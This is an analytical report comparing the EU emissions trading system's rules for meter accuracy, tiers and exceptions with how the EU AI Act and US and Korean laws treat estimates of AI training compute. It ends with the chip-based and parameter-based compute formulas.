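- have the meter calibrated regularly by an accredited institute, or show that another calibration is suitable;
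- maintain procedures for checking the equipment and handling its data.

The other option is to multiply the uncertainty found in a calibration by a "conservative adjustment factor", because a meter performs better on the test bench than in a working plant. The operator proposes the factor, based on experience with that meter or similar ones, and the authority must approve it.

If the operator lacks better information, it can consult the European Commission's list of cautious values for common instruments. An ultrasonic gas meter has an uncertainty of 2%, which is enough for tier 3, while one that clamps onto the outside of the pipe has 4%, enough only for tier 2. A Coriolis meter for liquids, which measures mass flow, has an uncertainty of 1%, enough for tier 4. A turbine gas meter has an uncertainty of 1.5% over most of its range but 3% in the lowest fifth, so an operator that buys one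 far too large for its gas flow could drop to tier 2.

These values leave out drift, the gradual loss of accuracy between calibrations. An operator with no data on drift is supposed to assume between 5% and 7.5%, depending on how corrosive and dusty the surroundings are. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a meter with an uncertainty of 1.5% and an assumed drift of 5% has a combined uncertainty of about 5.2%. Adding drift therefore moves the meter from tier 4 to tier 1, which gives operators a strong incentive to keep their calibration records.

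The operator has to carry out a full assessment only if none of these shortcuts works, and even then it can reuse parts of them. For example, the Commission describes a plant that measures a liquid fuel with a legally controlled turbine meter. The meter gives the volume, but the MRR requires the mass, so the plant also measures the density with an instrument that no shortcut covers. The operator can combine the legal maximum error for the volume with its own estimate of the error in the density.

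Fuel suppliers' meters have to meet the same tiers. If a supplier's meter is under legal control and the legal limit on its error is strict enough, the operator needs no further evidence of its uncertainty. Otherwise the operator has to obtain evidence from the supplier. An operator that relies on invoices must also show that it and the supplier are independent. The Commission regards independence as a safeguard that the invoices are meaningful, presumably because a seller loses money if the meter reads low and a buyer loses money if it reads high. A subsidiary selling fuel to its parent company would have no such conflict. For natural gas, a common intermediate arrangement is that the supplier owns and maintains the meter but the operator reads it.

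An operator that uses its own meter must also keep its proof of accuracy valid. Article 28 of the European Commission's regulation requires it to compare the calibration results with the tier's limit at least once a year and after every calibration. If the results exceed the limit, the operator must correct the problem and notify the authority. The Commission's guidance warns against practices such as postponing a calibration because a quick check looked fine, or calibrating a meter without then correcting its readings. Some meters are hard to reach while the plant is running. If the operator would have to wait a long time for a shutdown, it needs the authority's approval for another way of checking them.

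### When a plant changes size

The authority can let an operator keep its monitoring plan after a single year above the limit for its plant's category. Otherwise, operators near a limit might have to buy new meters and rewrite their plans because of one unusual year. The operator must satisfy the authority that it did not exceed the limit in the previous five years and will not do so again. The European Commission gives the example of a category A plant that emits 51,000 tonnes in one year after five years below 50,000. If the operator exceeds the limit again within the next five years, it must change the plan to meet the higher category's requirements.

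The same tolerance applies to source streams and to the 25,000-tonne limit for low emissions. For instance, a plant's emissions may rise above 25,000 tonnes in a year when it runs an old, inefficient reserve boiler while repairing the main one. The operator can easily explain why this will not recur after the repairs.

After a lasting change to a plant, the operator has to use a conservative estimate of future emissions, because past averages no longer describe the plant. In another of the Commission's examples, a plant averaged 349,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2020 and so started the current period in category B. In 2023 it adds a heat and power unit designed to emit around 200,000 tonnes a year. The new estimate of 549,000 tonnes moves the plant to category C, and the operator has to submit a revised plan without waiting for the higher emissions to appear in verified reports.

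Two years later the plant starts capturing 100,000 tonnes of CO2 a year and sending it to underground storage. That would bring its emissions down to 449,000 tonnes, but it stays in category C because captured CO2 still counts towards its size. It still has to revise its monitoring plan again because the capture project has changed how the plant works.

The MRR does not specify a period for classifying source streams. The Commission advises operators to check the classes after any change in the plant's capacity or operations, and at least once a year, for example when they finish the annual emissions report and can see which streams have exceeded the limits for their class.

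## Granting exceptions, and how the system has worked in practice

An operator can ask the authority for an exception if it cannot reach a required tier or could do so only at great expense. The MRR uses a formula to define when the cost is too high, so the operator and the authority don't have to argue each case from scratch. Member states report every year on how monitoring works in their country. According to the figures for 2024, about one in six of the largest plants had an exception from the highest tiers.

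### The cost test

Article 18 of the MRR compares the cost of an improvement with its benefit, and the cost is unreasonable if it is higher. In the European Commission's guidance, a cost is reasonable if

$C < P \times AEm \times (U_{curr} - U_{new})$

$C$ is the cost in euros per year, and $P$ is a fixed allowance price of €80 a tonne. $AEm$ is the average annual emissions from the source stream over the last three years. $U_{curr}$ is the uncertainty the operator achieves now, and $U_{new}$ is the maximum uncertainty allowed by the tier the operator would reach.

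In the guidance's example, an operator has to replace a worn-out meter. Meter A costs €40,000 and has an uncertainty of 2.8%, which meets tier 2. Meter B costs €70,000 and has an uncertainty of 2.1%, which meets tier 3. Conditions at the plant are rough, so the operator expects either meter to last five years. The operator has to buy a meter anyway, so only the €30,000 difference counts, which is €6,000 a year. Labour and maintenance cost about the same for both meters, so the comparison leaves them out.

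The source stream emits 120,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. Going from 2.8% to tier 3's limit of 2.5% is an improvement of 0.3 percentage points, so the benefit in euros per year is

$0.003 \times 120{,}000 \times 80 = 28{,}800$

This is almost five times the cost, so the authority can insist on meter B. With the same two meters, the cost would be unreasonable only for a stream of less than 25,000 tonnes a year.

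The example stops at tier 3, but a stream of 120,000 tonnes is too large to count as minor, and the plant is almost certainly in category B or C. If the stream is a fuel, the operator would normally have to meet tier 4 (±1.5%). Under the same formula, reducing the uncertainty from 2.8% to 1.5% is worth €124,800 a year. Over five years, the operator could spend up to €624,000 more than the price of meter A before the cost became unreasonable. An operator of this size would probably find it hard to avoid tier 4 on cost alone.

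The formula compares the current method's actual uncertainty with the limit of the next tier, which can understate the improvement. Meter B's uncertainty is 0.7 percentage points lower than meter A's, but the formula counts only 0.3 of those points. If meter A had an uncertainty of 2.6%, the formula would count only 0.1 points, and the benefit would fall to €9,600.

The benefit is also a convention, since the Commission concedes that the value of more precise metering is hard to express in money. The €28,800 a year for meter B is the notional price of 360 tonnes, the amount by which the uncertainty range narrows on either side, and is not income for the operator. If errors follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of them are less than half the maximum the range allows, and they can go in either direction. The formula therefore puts a fairly high value on accuracy.

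### The fixed price and the minimum amounts

The price of €80 is close to the market price of July 2026, but that price changes. In 2024, auction prices varied from €49.50 on 23 February to €75.35 on 3 June, according to the European Commission's (2025) report on that year's carbon market. Suppose an improvement narrows the range by 360 tonnes and costs €20,000 a year. Its benefit would have been €17,820 at the February price, so the operator could have refused to make it, but €27,126 at the June price, so the operator would have had to make it.

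A fixed price avoids this. When the European Commission updated the price, it wanted a figure closer to the prevailing carbon price, but it kept the figure fixed for legal certainty and to spare operators frequent changes to their monitoring plans (draft amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066*, 2023).

Because the price is notional, the test does not depend on what an operator pays. Since January 2024, plants above 20 megawatts that burn municipal waste have had to monitor and report their emissions but not surrender allowances. An authority can presumably apply the €80 price to them as it does to a power station.

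Some improvements do not directly reduce a measurable uncertainty. An operator might replace a default value with laboratory analysis, take more samples or tighten its data controls. For these, the formula uses a flat 1% in place of the reduction in uncertainty, which makes the benefit 80 cents per tonne of annual emissions. For the 120,000-tonne stream, this comes to €96,000 a year, more than three times the benefit of meter B. The 1% is a rule of thumb, so it understates the value of analysis for a plant whose coal differs from the national average by 3% and overstates it for a plant with typical coal.

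Improvements that cost less than €4,000 a year in total, or €1,000 for an installation with low emissions, always count as reasonable, so an operator cannot object to them even if the cost exceeds the calculated benefit. If meter B measured a stream of 10,000 tonnes, its benefit would be €2,400 a year. The operator would still have to buy it if it cost an extra €3,500 a year, provided that the plant was not a low-emission installation and had no other improvements to pay for.

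The operator makes the cost estimate itself and has an incentive to estimate high. The rules limit overestimation to some extent. The operator may count only costs beyond those of the alternative, and it must spread the price of equipment over its economic lifetime. If one weighbridge serves several source streams, the emissions from all of them count towards the benefit. The Commission also publishes a spreadsheet for the calculation.

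### How far a tier can drop

An operator can also claim that a requirement is technically infeasible. This is a separate test under Article 17 and does not involve weighing costs against benefits. The operator has to show that it lacks the resources to meet the requirement within the required time. This might apply to a meter that has to go into a pipe the plant cannot open before its next major shutdown.

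A successful claim lets the operator use a lower tier, but only within limits. For major source streams, Article 26 of the MRR normally allows a category C plant to go one tier below the requirement and a category A or B plant up to two, with tier 1 as the minimum. For minor streams, any plant may go down to tier 1 if it can justify doing so. A category C plant that cannot afford a tier 4 gas meter must therefore still measure its gas to within ±2.5%, while a category B plant could drop to ±5%.

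### The fall-back methodology

Occasionally a plant cannot meet even tier 1 for one of its fuels or materials. In the Commission's fictitious steel plant, that material is recycled scrap from electronic devices, which the operator burns in a rotary kiln. The scrap varies so much that the operator might have to infer its carbon content from the heat and mass entering and leaving the kiln.

An operator's monitoring method may be reasonably precise but not correspond to any tier, so the operator would break the rules by using it. The European Commission calls this "pseudo-non-compliance". To prevent it, Article 22 allows a "fall-back methodology" if the operator cannot reach tier 1 by calculation for at least one major or minor source stream without unreasonable costs, and cannot reach tier 1 by measuring the gas in the chimney either. De-minimis streams do not need the exemption because a cautious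 estimate is enough for them.

The operator then has to keep the uncertainty of the whole plant's emissions below a single limit:

| Installation | Limit on the plant's overall uncertainty |
| --- | --- |
| Category A | 7.5% |
| Category B | 5.0% |
| Category C | 2.5% |

The steel plant emits 557,000 tonnes, so its 2.5% uncertainty limit is about 13,900 tonnes. Suppose the uncertainty is 2.5% for the coal boiler, or 10,000 tonnes, and 2% for the natural gas, or 2,000 tonnes, and ignore the de-minimis streams. If the errors are independent, the recycled material can have an uncertainty of up to about 9,500 tonnes, or 19% of its 50,000 tonnes. That is much looser than the ±7.5% tier 1 allows for a quantity of fuel. The plant can still meet its overall limit because most of its emissions come from sources it monitors well. A plant that emitted only those 50,000 tonnes would be in category A,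 and its operator would have to determine them to within 7.5%.

The limit for the whole plant restricts the uncertainty of total emissions, whereas the tiers restrict only the uncertainty of individual inputs. It also creates more work, because the operator has to carry out a full uncertainty assessment to an international standard every year and submit it with the emissions report for the verifier to check. The shortcuts for proving a meter's accuracy do not replace this assessment. If the plant no longer meets the conditions for the exemption, the operator must change its plan and return to the tiers.

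The Commission advises operators to avoid the method if they can and to use ordinary tiers for as much of the plant as possible. One drawback is that the authority cannot easily compare one plant's individual method with those of other plants.

### Exceptions in 2024

Article 21 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), which established the EU ETS, requires member states to report to the Commission every year on how they apply the directive. The Commission publishes a summary of these reports. The latest covers 2024, but uses 2023 figures for Cyprus, which had not reported in time.

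The system covered 8,704 installations in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), a set of tables accompanying the summary. Category A had 6,186 installations, including 4,872 with low emissions, category B had 1,951, and category C had 567.

In category C, 97 plants in 18 countries, or 17.1% of the category, fell short of the highest tier for at least one input for a major source stream. This may have been permitted, because an authority can authorise a lower tier on grounds of cost or feasibility. The number was 98 a year earlier, but it is unclear from the totals whether the same plants kept their exceptions or other plants replaced them.

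A sixth of the largest plants is not a small share, though the European Commission introduces the figure with "only". A rough calculation suggests that the effect on total emissions is modest. Suppose the 97 plants are of average size for category C, each measures its fuel to tier 3 instead of tier 4, and all the additional errors go in the same direction. Even if category C produced all the emissions from installations (1,033 million tonnes in 2024), the total would be out by a further 0.17%, or 1.8 million tonnes. Allowances for these emissions would cost about €139 million at the July 2026 price. In practice the errors would probably partly cancel out, but some of the exceptions may concern emission factors, where a lower tier has no fixed limit on uncertainty.

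The summary gives no corresponding figure for the 1,951 category B plants, which also have to apply the highest tiers to major source streams but may drop further below them. The number of exceptions across the system could therefore be considerably higher than 97.

Fall-back methods are rare. In 2024, 31 plants in 12 countries used one, six more than in 2023. These methods covered about 2.0 million tonnes of emissions, roughly 0.2% of the total from installations. One plant in the Netherlands with a complex set-up accounted for 52% of that amount. The existing tiers seem to suit nearly all plants, or at least few operators find it worthwhile to leave them.

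Most plants also calculate their emissions instead of measuring them. Only 274, or 3.2%, measured any of their emissions continuously in the chimney, and 53 of these measured nitrous oxide, for which the MRR requires this method. The Commission says this is because continuous measurement takes money and expertise that many smaller operators lack.

Countries can also take small plants out of the EU ETS altogether. A plant that emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year can leave if the country reduces the plant's emissions by other means. Countries can also exclude plants below 2,500 tonnes and back-up units that run no more than 300 hours a year. In 2024, 15 countries used these options for 621 plants, which together emitted 3.5 million tonnes. Four other plants had to return because they had exceeded the threshold.

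### Differences between countries

The rules are the same everywhere, but national authorities put different amounts of effort into applying them. Some of the differences are administrative. Sixteen countries charge operators nothing for a permit and monitoring plan approval, while Poland charges about €19 and Northern Ireland €9,301. Six countries leave everything to one central authority. Others involve local authorities, and in 11 of those a central authority also regularly reviews monitoring plans and emissions reports. Four countries (Denmark, Finland, Lithuania and the Netherlands) allow simplified monitoring plans for low-risk plants.

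The differences in checking are more important, because an approved plan is worth little if the operator does not follow it. The European Commission lists the share of emissions reports that each authority compared with the monitoring plan in 2024, and the share that it analysed in detail:

| Country | Compared with the plan | Analysed in detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 5% | 5% |
| Belgium | 7% | 10% |
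| Austria | 20% | 20% |
| Czechia | 45% | 45% |
| Germany | 100% | 27% |
| France | 100% | 30% |
| Netherlands | 100% | 100% |
| Poland | 100% | 100% |

Of the 27 countries that gave a figure for the share of reports checked against the plan, 21 reported 100%. These are the countries' own figures, and authorities may differ in what they count as a "detailed" analysis. The verifier has already compared every report with the plan, so an authority might reasonably concentrate on risky plants, and a low share does not necessarily indicate neglect. Sweden checks few reports but is one of 18 countries whose authorities carried out on-site inspections.

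Authorities rejected 37 verified emissions reports in 2024, of which 30 were in France, four in Poland or Belgium and three in Lithuania. Germany compared every report with its monitoring plan and rejected none. It seems more likely that the French authority formally rejects reports where others ask for a correction than that French operators and their verifiers are unusually careless.

The data on verifiers are similarly uneven. There were 94 accredited verifiers for installations in 2024. One, in Romania, had its accreditation suspended, and none lost it. The European Commission concludes that verifiers largely comply with the rules. But all 45 complaints about verifiers came from four countries, including 21 from Spain and 14 from Denmark. Either verifiers elsewhere gave no cause for complaint, or the other countries are less likely to receive or record complaints.

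On approval, the tables cover fees and coordination but not how many plans authorities refused or sent back for changes, or how long they took to decide. This makes it hard to tell whether authorities in two different countries would give the same answer on a doubtful plan.

Operators also have concerns about how the rules work. In January 2026, more than 50 representatives of plants in sectors such as cement, chemicals and paper attended a Commission workshop on day-to-day compliance. According to The Brussels Times' *EU emissions trading system faces scrutiny as industries call for clearer rules* (2026), one subject was how emissions monitoring interacts with the separate reports that plants file on their activity levels.

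### Compliance and accuracy

The Commission reports that operators responsible for more than 99% of emissions from power generation, industry and aviation met their obligations on time in the 2024 cycle. Authorities in nine countries fined 31 installations for surrendering too few allowances. The penalty is €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne of emissions not covered by an allowance, and the operator still has to surrender the missing allowances.

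These figures compare the allowances an operator surrendered with the emissions it reported, so an operator whose meter reads 2% low counts as fully compliant if it surrenders allowances for the resulting total.

When a report is missing or defective, the authority makes a conservative estimate instead, and these estimates are a better sign of trouble with the data. In 2024, authorities in 12 countries made them for 62 installations. (The Commission puts this at about 0.55% of all installations, but 62 out of 8,704 is 0.7%.) Some plants needed estimates for several years, and only 33 of the 87 estimates were for 2024, so problems with a report can take more than a year to resolve. The number of estimates depends partly on how closely each authority checks reports, so a country with none may have good data or weak checks.

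None of these statistics compares reported emissions with an independent measurement. Eighteen countries cross-checked at least some reports against other data in 2024, which could provide such a comparison, but the Commission publishes only the share of reports checked, not the discrepancies found. The available figures show that most large plants use the prescribed methods, but not whether the reported totals are more accurate as a result.

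### From guidelines to a regulation

Tiers are older than the MRR. In its early years the EU ETS had "Monitoring and Reporting Guidelines", and a European Environment Agency review from that time has a chapter on how they were applied. One of its headings concerns installations that temporarily applied different tiers from those agreed with the authority, so operators and authorities were already agreeing on tiers and dealing with exceptions.

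For the trading period that began in 2013, the Commission replaced the guidelines with Regulation 601/2012, the first MRR, and issued Regulation 600/2012 on verification. Its *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* lists a joint impact assessment for the two from June 2012. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, which leaves less room for national variation, though the differences in checking show that some remains. The Commission reissued both regulations in 2018 and has amended the MRR several times since.

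Reviews of the system have tended to focus on its procedures. The questionnaire for the European Commission's *Fourth ETS MRAV* (2016), a compliance review, mostly covered the annual cycle, including questions on the content and assessment of monitoring plans and on tier requirements. The European Environment Agency's *Application of the European Union Emissions Trading Directive* (2017) analyses what member states themselves reported under Article 21.

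The Commission evidently considers the approach a success, since it has extended it to other sectors. The monitoring rules for shipping, which joined the EU ETS in 2024, follow those for the older sectors. The Commission's 2023 draft rules for the EU's separate trading system for fuels used in buildings and road transport set stricter tiers for larger emitters. They also kept the existing exceptions, with an adapted cost test.

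The 2013 change can't serve as a before-and-after test of the tiers, because the earlier guidelines already contained them. Comparing reported totals would not isolate the tiers' effect either, since emissions also vary with the economy and the range of plants in the system. Even at a single plant, a 2% fall in reported emissions after the operator installs a better meter could mean that the plant burned less fuel. A more convincing test would run the old and new methods side by side at a sample of plants and compare the totals.

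## What AI developers must already estimate and report

None of the main AI laws requires a developer to have its method of counting training compute approved. The EU's AI Act comes closest to the emissions procedure. Under the Act, a developer should estimate its compute before it starts training a large model. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has to report it to the Commission and explain the method used. Laws in California, New York and South Korea also contain compute thresholds, but developers work out for themselves whether a model exceeds them.

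### Thresholds in the AI Act

Most developers cross a lower threshold before they reach the $10^{25}$ FLOP of Article 51(2). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication. For example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

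The consultation draft suggested $10^{22}$ FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The European Commission raised the figure because several of the small models it had used as examples came from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative. The remaining examples show how rough the threshold is. Training a language model with one billion parameters took $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, almost nine times the $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP used for one with 3.8 billion parameters.

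The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI of the Act includes the compute used for training, the training time and the energy consumption. Developers of open-source models are exempt under certain conditions, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. The documentation mostly stays with the developer. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, receives the information meant for it only if it asks, according to the *Model Documentation Form* in the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act.

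The guidelines also use compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. This generally happens if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, so the original developer's compute figure can determine whether the other company has those duties.

### An estimate before training starts

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the $10^{25}$ threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second condition usually applies first, because developers allocate chips and money to a large training run well in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate cumulative compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then, possibly months before there is a model to examine.

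A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must closely track its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. Suppose it plans a run of $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and decides halfway through to add reinforcement learning that needs another $3 \times 10^{24}$. The expected total is now $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, so the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, even though it has not yet used most of that compute.

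The notification should include the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe the method, including any approximations the developer made for lack of precise information. This description resembles a very short monitoring plan, but the Commission receives it together with the result, whereas an EU ETS operator submits its plan before there is a result. A developer that estimates $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just below the threshold, sends no notification, so the Commission does not routinely see the method in the cases where a different one could most easily have changed whether notification was required.

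There is also no counterpart to the annual emissions report. The notification covers the estimate that triggered it. The developer must keep its documentation up to date as training continues, but the guidelines set no deadline for sending the Commission a final total and explaining any difference from the estimate.

The size of the figure can matter even above the threshold. If a developer argues that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class despite the compute used, the European Commission will consider, among other things, how far the compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. A model at $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ presumably has a better chance than one at $5 \times 10^{25}$, which gives the developer a reason to estimate low. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, it can reverse that decision on learning that the developer's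 information was substantially incorrect.

### The 30% margin

The European Commission lets developers use any estimation method, provided that in their "best judgement" the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. The guidelines describe both the chip-based and the model-based approach but require neither. The Commission says it allows the 30% margin because precise estimates are difficult, for example when training is not yet complete. It also expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

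The AI Act's 30% limit applies to every model, whatever its size, and is much looser than anything in the EU ETS. Even the ETS fall-back methodology, whose limit also applies to a total instead of a single input, allows small plants no more than 7.5% and large ones less.

The 30% is also less well defined, because the guidelines give no confidence level, whereas the MRR specifies 95%. If a developer takes 30% to mean one standard deviation, the allowed uncertainty at 95% confidence is about 59%. Since the test is the developer's own judgement, a developer whose estimate turns out to be 50% too low has not necessarily ignored the guidelines.

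If the true total is between $7 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, an estimate within the 30% margin can fall on either side of the $10^{25}$ threshold. The two estimates in the first section's example, $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, would both be within the margin if the true total were $1.02 \times 10^{25}$, but only the second would lead to a notification. A developer that made both calculations and kept the lower one could hardly call it its best judgement, but the Commission could challenge this only if it learned of the other calculation.

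This matters only briefly for a developer that keeps building larger models. If its training compute grows as fast as that of notable models in general, its largest models would pass through the doubtful range in about five months. After that, even a poor estimate would correctly place them above the threshold. The margin is a bigger problem with a developer that wants to stay just below the threshold, because it can design one model after another to fall within the range.

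### The power to prescribe a method

The Commission could replace this freedom with a common method. Article 53(5) (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*) allows it to adopt delegated acts that set out how to measure and calculate the figures in the documentation, so that they are "comparable and verifiable". (A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under a power granted in the underlying law.) The article refers specifically to the points of Annex XI on compute and energy.

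As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), since superseded, allowed for its use by committing signatories to report compute in line with any resulting act.

The rules have hardly changed since 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the package of amendments that entered into force in July, changes Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. In late August 2026, the European Commission's publication page for the guidelines still offered only the July 2025 text, which seems not to have been revised since.

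A delegated act could probably reproduce much of the MRR's tier system by listing acceptable methods, specifying the records each one needs and perhaps limiting the uncertainty. It would formally govern the documentation and not the notification under Article 52, but a developer would find it hard to justify using two methods for the same model.

Requiring developers to get the AI Office's approval before they train a model would most likely need an amendment to the AI Act itself. It would be a substantial new obligation, and under the EU treaties a delegated act can only supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. At present, the European Commission encourages developers to stay in informal contact with the AI Office while they train their models. A developer could use this contact to ask whether its method is acceptable, but it does not have to ask, and the guidelines do not make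 the answer binding.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the developer.

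The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned the safety and security of models, including outside evaluations, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not list compute among the subjects. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, but these were about safety incidents.

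The extent of the Commission's power to check a figure is also uncertain. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows it to demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the parameters learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Records of the training run are not on the list, but the list is open-ended and can extend to any access that the developer's own employees have, so the Commission might be able to obtain the logs that way. It could also request the documentation. In general it has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and requests for information restart that period. A developer would therefore be wise to keep its calculations and logs for at least that long.

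### Laws outside the EU

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They do not have to publish a FLOP figure, and the law does not specify a counting method or level of precision, or require prior approval.

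New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. It too mainly covers safety procedures and incidents. It does not specify how to estimate compute or how precise the estimate must be, and it has no approval step.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of AI systems above a training compute threshold, which a presidential decree sets at $10^{26}$ FLOP of cumulative compute. These developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The Act itself does not prescribe a method or precision for calculating compute, or require developers to have their calculations approved.

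Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required the US Commerce Department to collect reports from owners of very large computing clusters and from companies training models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the department proposed that companies report every quarter, including on training runs planned for the next six months. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. The rule would have given the government advance notice of large training runs, but no control over how companies counted operations, and it would not have required any level of precision.

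The thresholds do not all count the same operations. California and the executive order count "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. The difference is small as long as developers train mainly in floating-point formats, but a developer that moved part of its training to integer arithmetic could have a different correct total for the same model under each definition.

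### Calls for a common standard

Researchers were asking for better compute measurement before any of these laws existed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) recommended that one or more AI laboratories measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail, then report on whether others could adopt the method. The purpose was to let developers make claims about their work that outsiders could check. Laws have since set thresholds that attach legal consequences to the amount of computing power used.

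A study published by the Commission's own research service, in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, gives similar advice. It calls for standardised methods and notes that compute is difficult to estimate for complex architectures. To verify a developer's figure, it suggests comparing the results of different estimation methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, though not specifically for compute.

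According to Uuk's summary of a November 2026 open letter, three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked the EU to build up the capacity to verify what AI developers declare about themselves, for example about their compute use. They argued that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on these declarations.

Reported compute is hard to verify without a standard method for estimating it, although a standard method does not by itself provide the capacity to verify. If developers may use any reasonable method, an inspector whose figure is 25% above the developer's has not shown that the developer did anything wrong.

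The argument against a standard is that it could soon be out of date. The European Commission considers it infeasible to list every activity that counts as training, because the activities are so varied and change so quickly. A method written for the models of 2020 would barely have covered reinforcement learning on the scale that developers now use it. The EU ETS has a milder form of this problem, and handles it by setting general rules in the MRR and leaving the details to each plant's monitoring plan. AI law has no equivalent of the monitoring plan, so the Commission can either prescribe details that may not last or leave them to the developer.

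The table compares the main elements of the emissions procedure with these laws. "In part" means the element exists in a weaker form, such as non-binding guidance. The last column covers both the executive order and the proposed reporting rule.

| Element of the emissions procedure | EU AI Act | California and New York | South Korea | US order of 2023 (rescinded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
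| Size threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on what counts towards the total | In part | In part | In part | No |
| Company acts before the activity starts | In part: estimate before training | No | No | In part: notice of planned runs |
| Company describes its method to the authority | In part: only above $10^{25}$ FLOP or on request | No | No | No |
| List of permitted methods | No, but the Commission has the power to set methods | No | No | No |
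| Required precision | In part: 30%, in the developer's judgement | No | No | No |
| Stricter precision for larger cases | No | No | No | No |
| Cost test for exceptions | No | No | No | No |
| Authority approves the method before use | No | No | No | No |
| Authority approves significant changes to the method | No | No | No | No |
| Independent verifier checks the total | No | No | No | No |

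## Estimating training compute and stating the error

The European Commission's guidelines give two ways to estimate training compute, one based on chips and the other on the model and its data. Both involve multiplying only a few numbers, so most of the error comes from the inputs. Some inputs are accurate to within a few per cent, while others can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Counting chips and time

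The hardware-based formula is

$C = N \times L \times H \times U$

$C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of chips and $L$ the time they ran, in seconds. $H$ is the peak performance of one chip in FLOP per second, and $U$ is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. For example, 10,000 chips that each have a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and run for 100 days at 40% utilisation perform about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

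The number of chips and the time come from the logs of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. These logs should be almost exact, but they record how long a job occupied the chips, which includes time spent waiting after a failure. They may also cover work on several models.

Peak performance depends on the chip and the number format. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) derives it for NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. The H100 has 132 processors, each of which can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle in a 16-bit format, at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. That is 989 trillion FLOP per second, and an 8-bit format doubles it. The error in $H$ therefore tends to be either close to zero or a factor of two. For example, aarnphm's online notes on Meta's Llama 3 give the 8-bit figure, 1,978 trillion, as the H100's 16-bit peak.

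Many developers now mix number formats within one training run. Suppose a chip does half its operations in 16-bit and half in 8-bit. It spends twice as long on the 16-bit half, so the correct peak is the harmonic mean of the two speeds, about 1,319 trillion FLOP per second. The simple average, 1,484 trillion, is 12.5% too high.

A similar problem arises with mixed hardware. The Commission tells developers to average the peaks of different chips, weighted by the number of each type, but this works only if all types achieve the same utilisation. Suppose half the chips have a peak of 989 trillion and run at 40%, while the other half have a peak of 300 trillion and run at 50%. Multiplying the average peak by the average utilisation gives a result about 6% too high. The developer can avoid this by calculating each type's compute separately.

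### Counting operations

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of times the model processes a piece of training data by the operations each pass requires. For large language models that use all their parameters for every token (a word or part of a word), the Commission gives the approximation

$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass, when the model processes the token, and about four in the backward pass, when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. The developer knows $P$ from the training configuration and $D$ from its data records, and can calculate the result before training starts.

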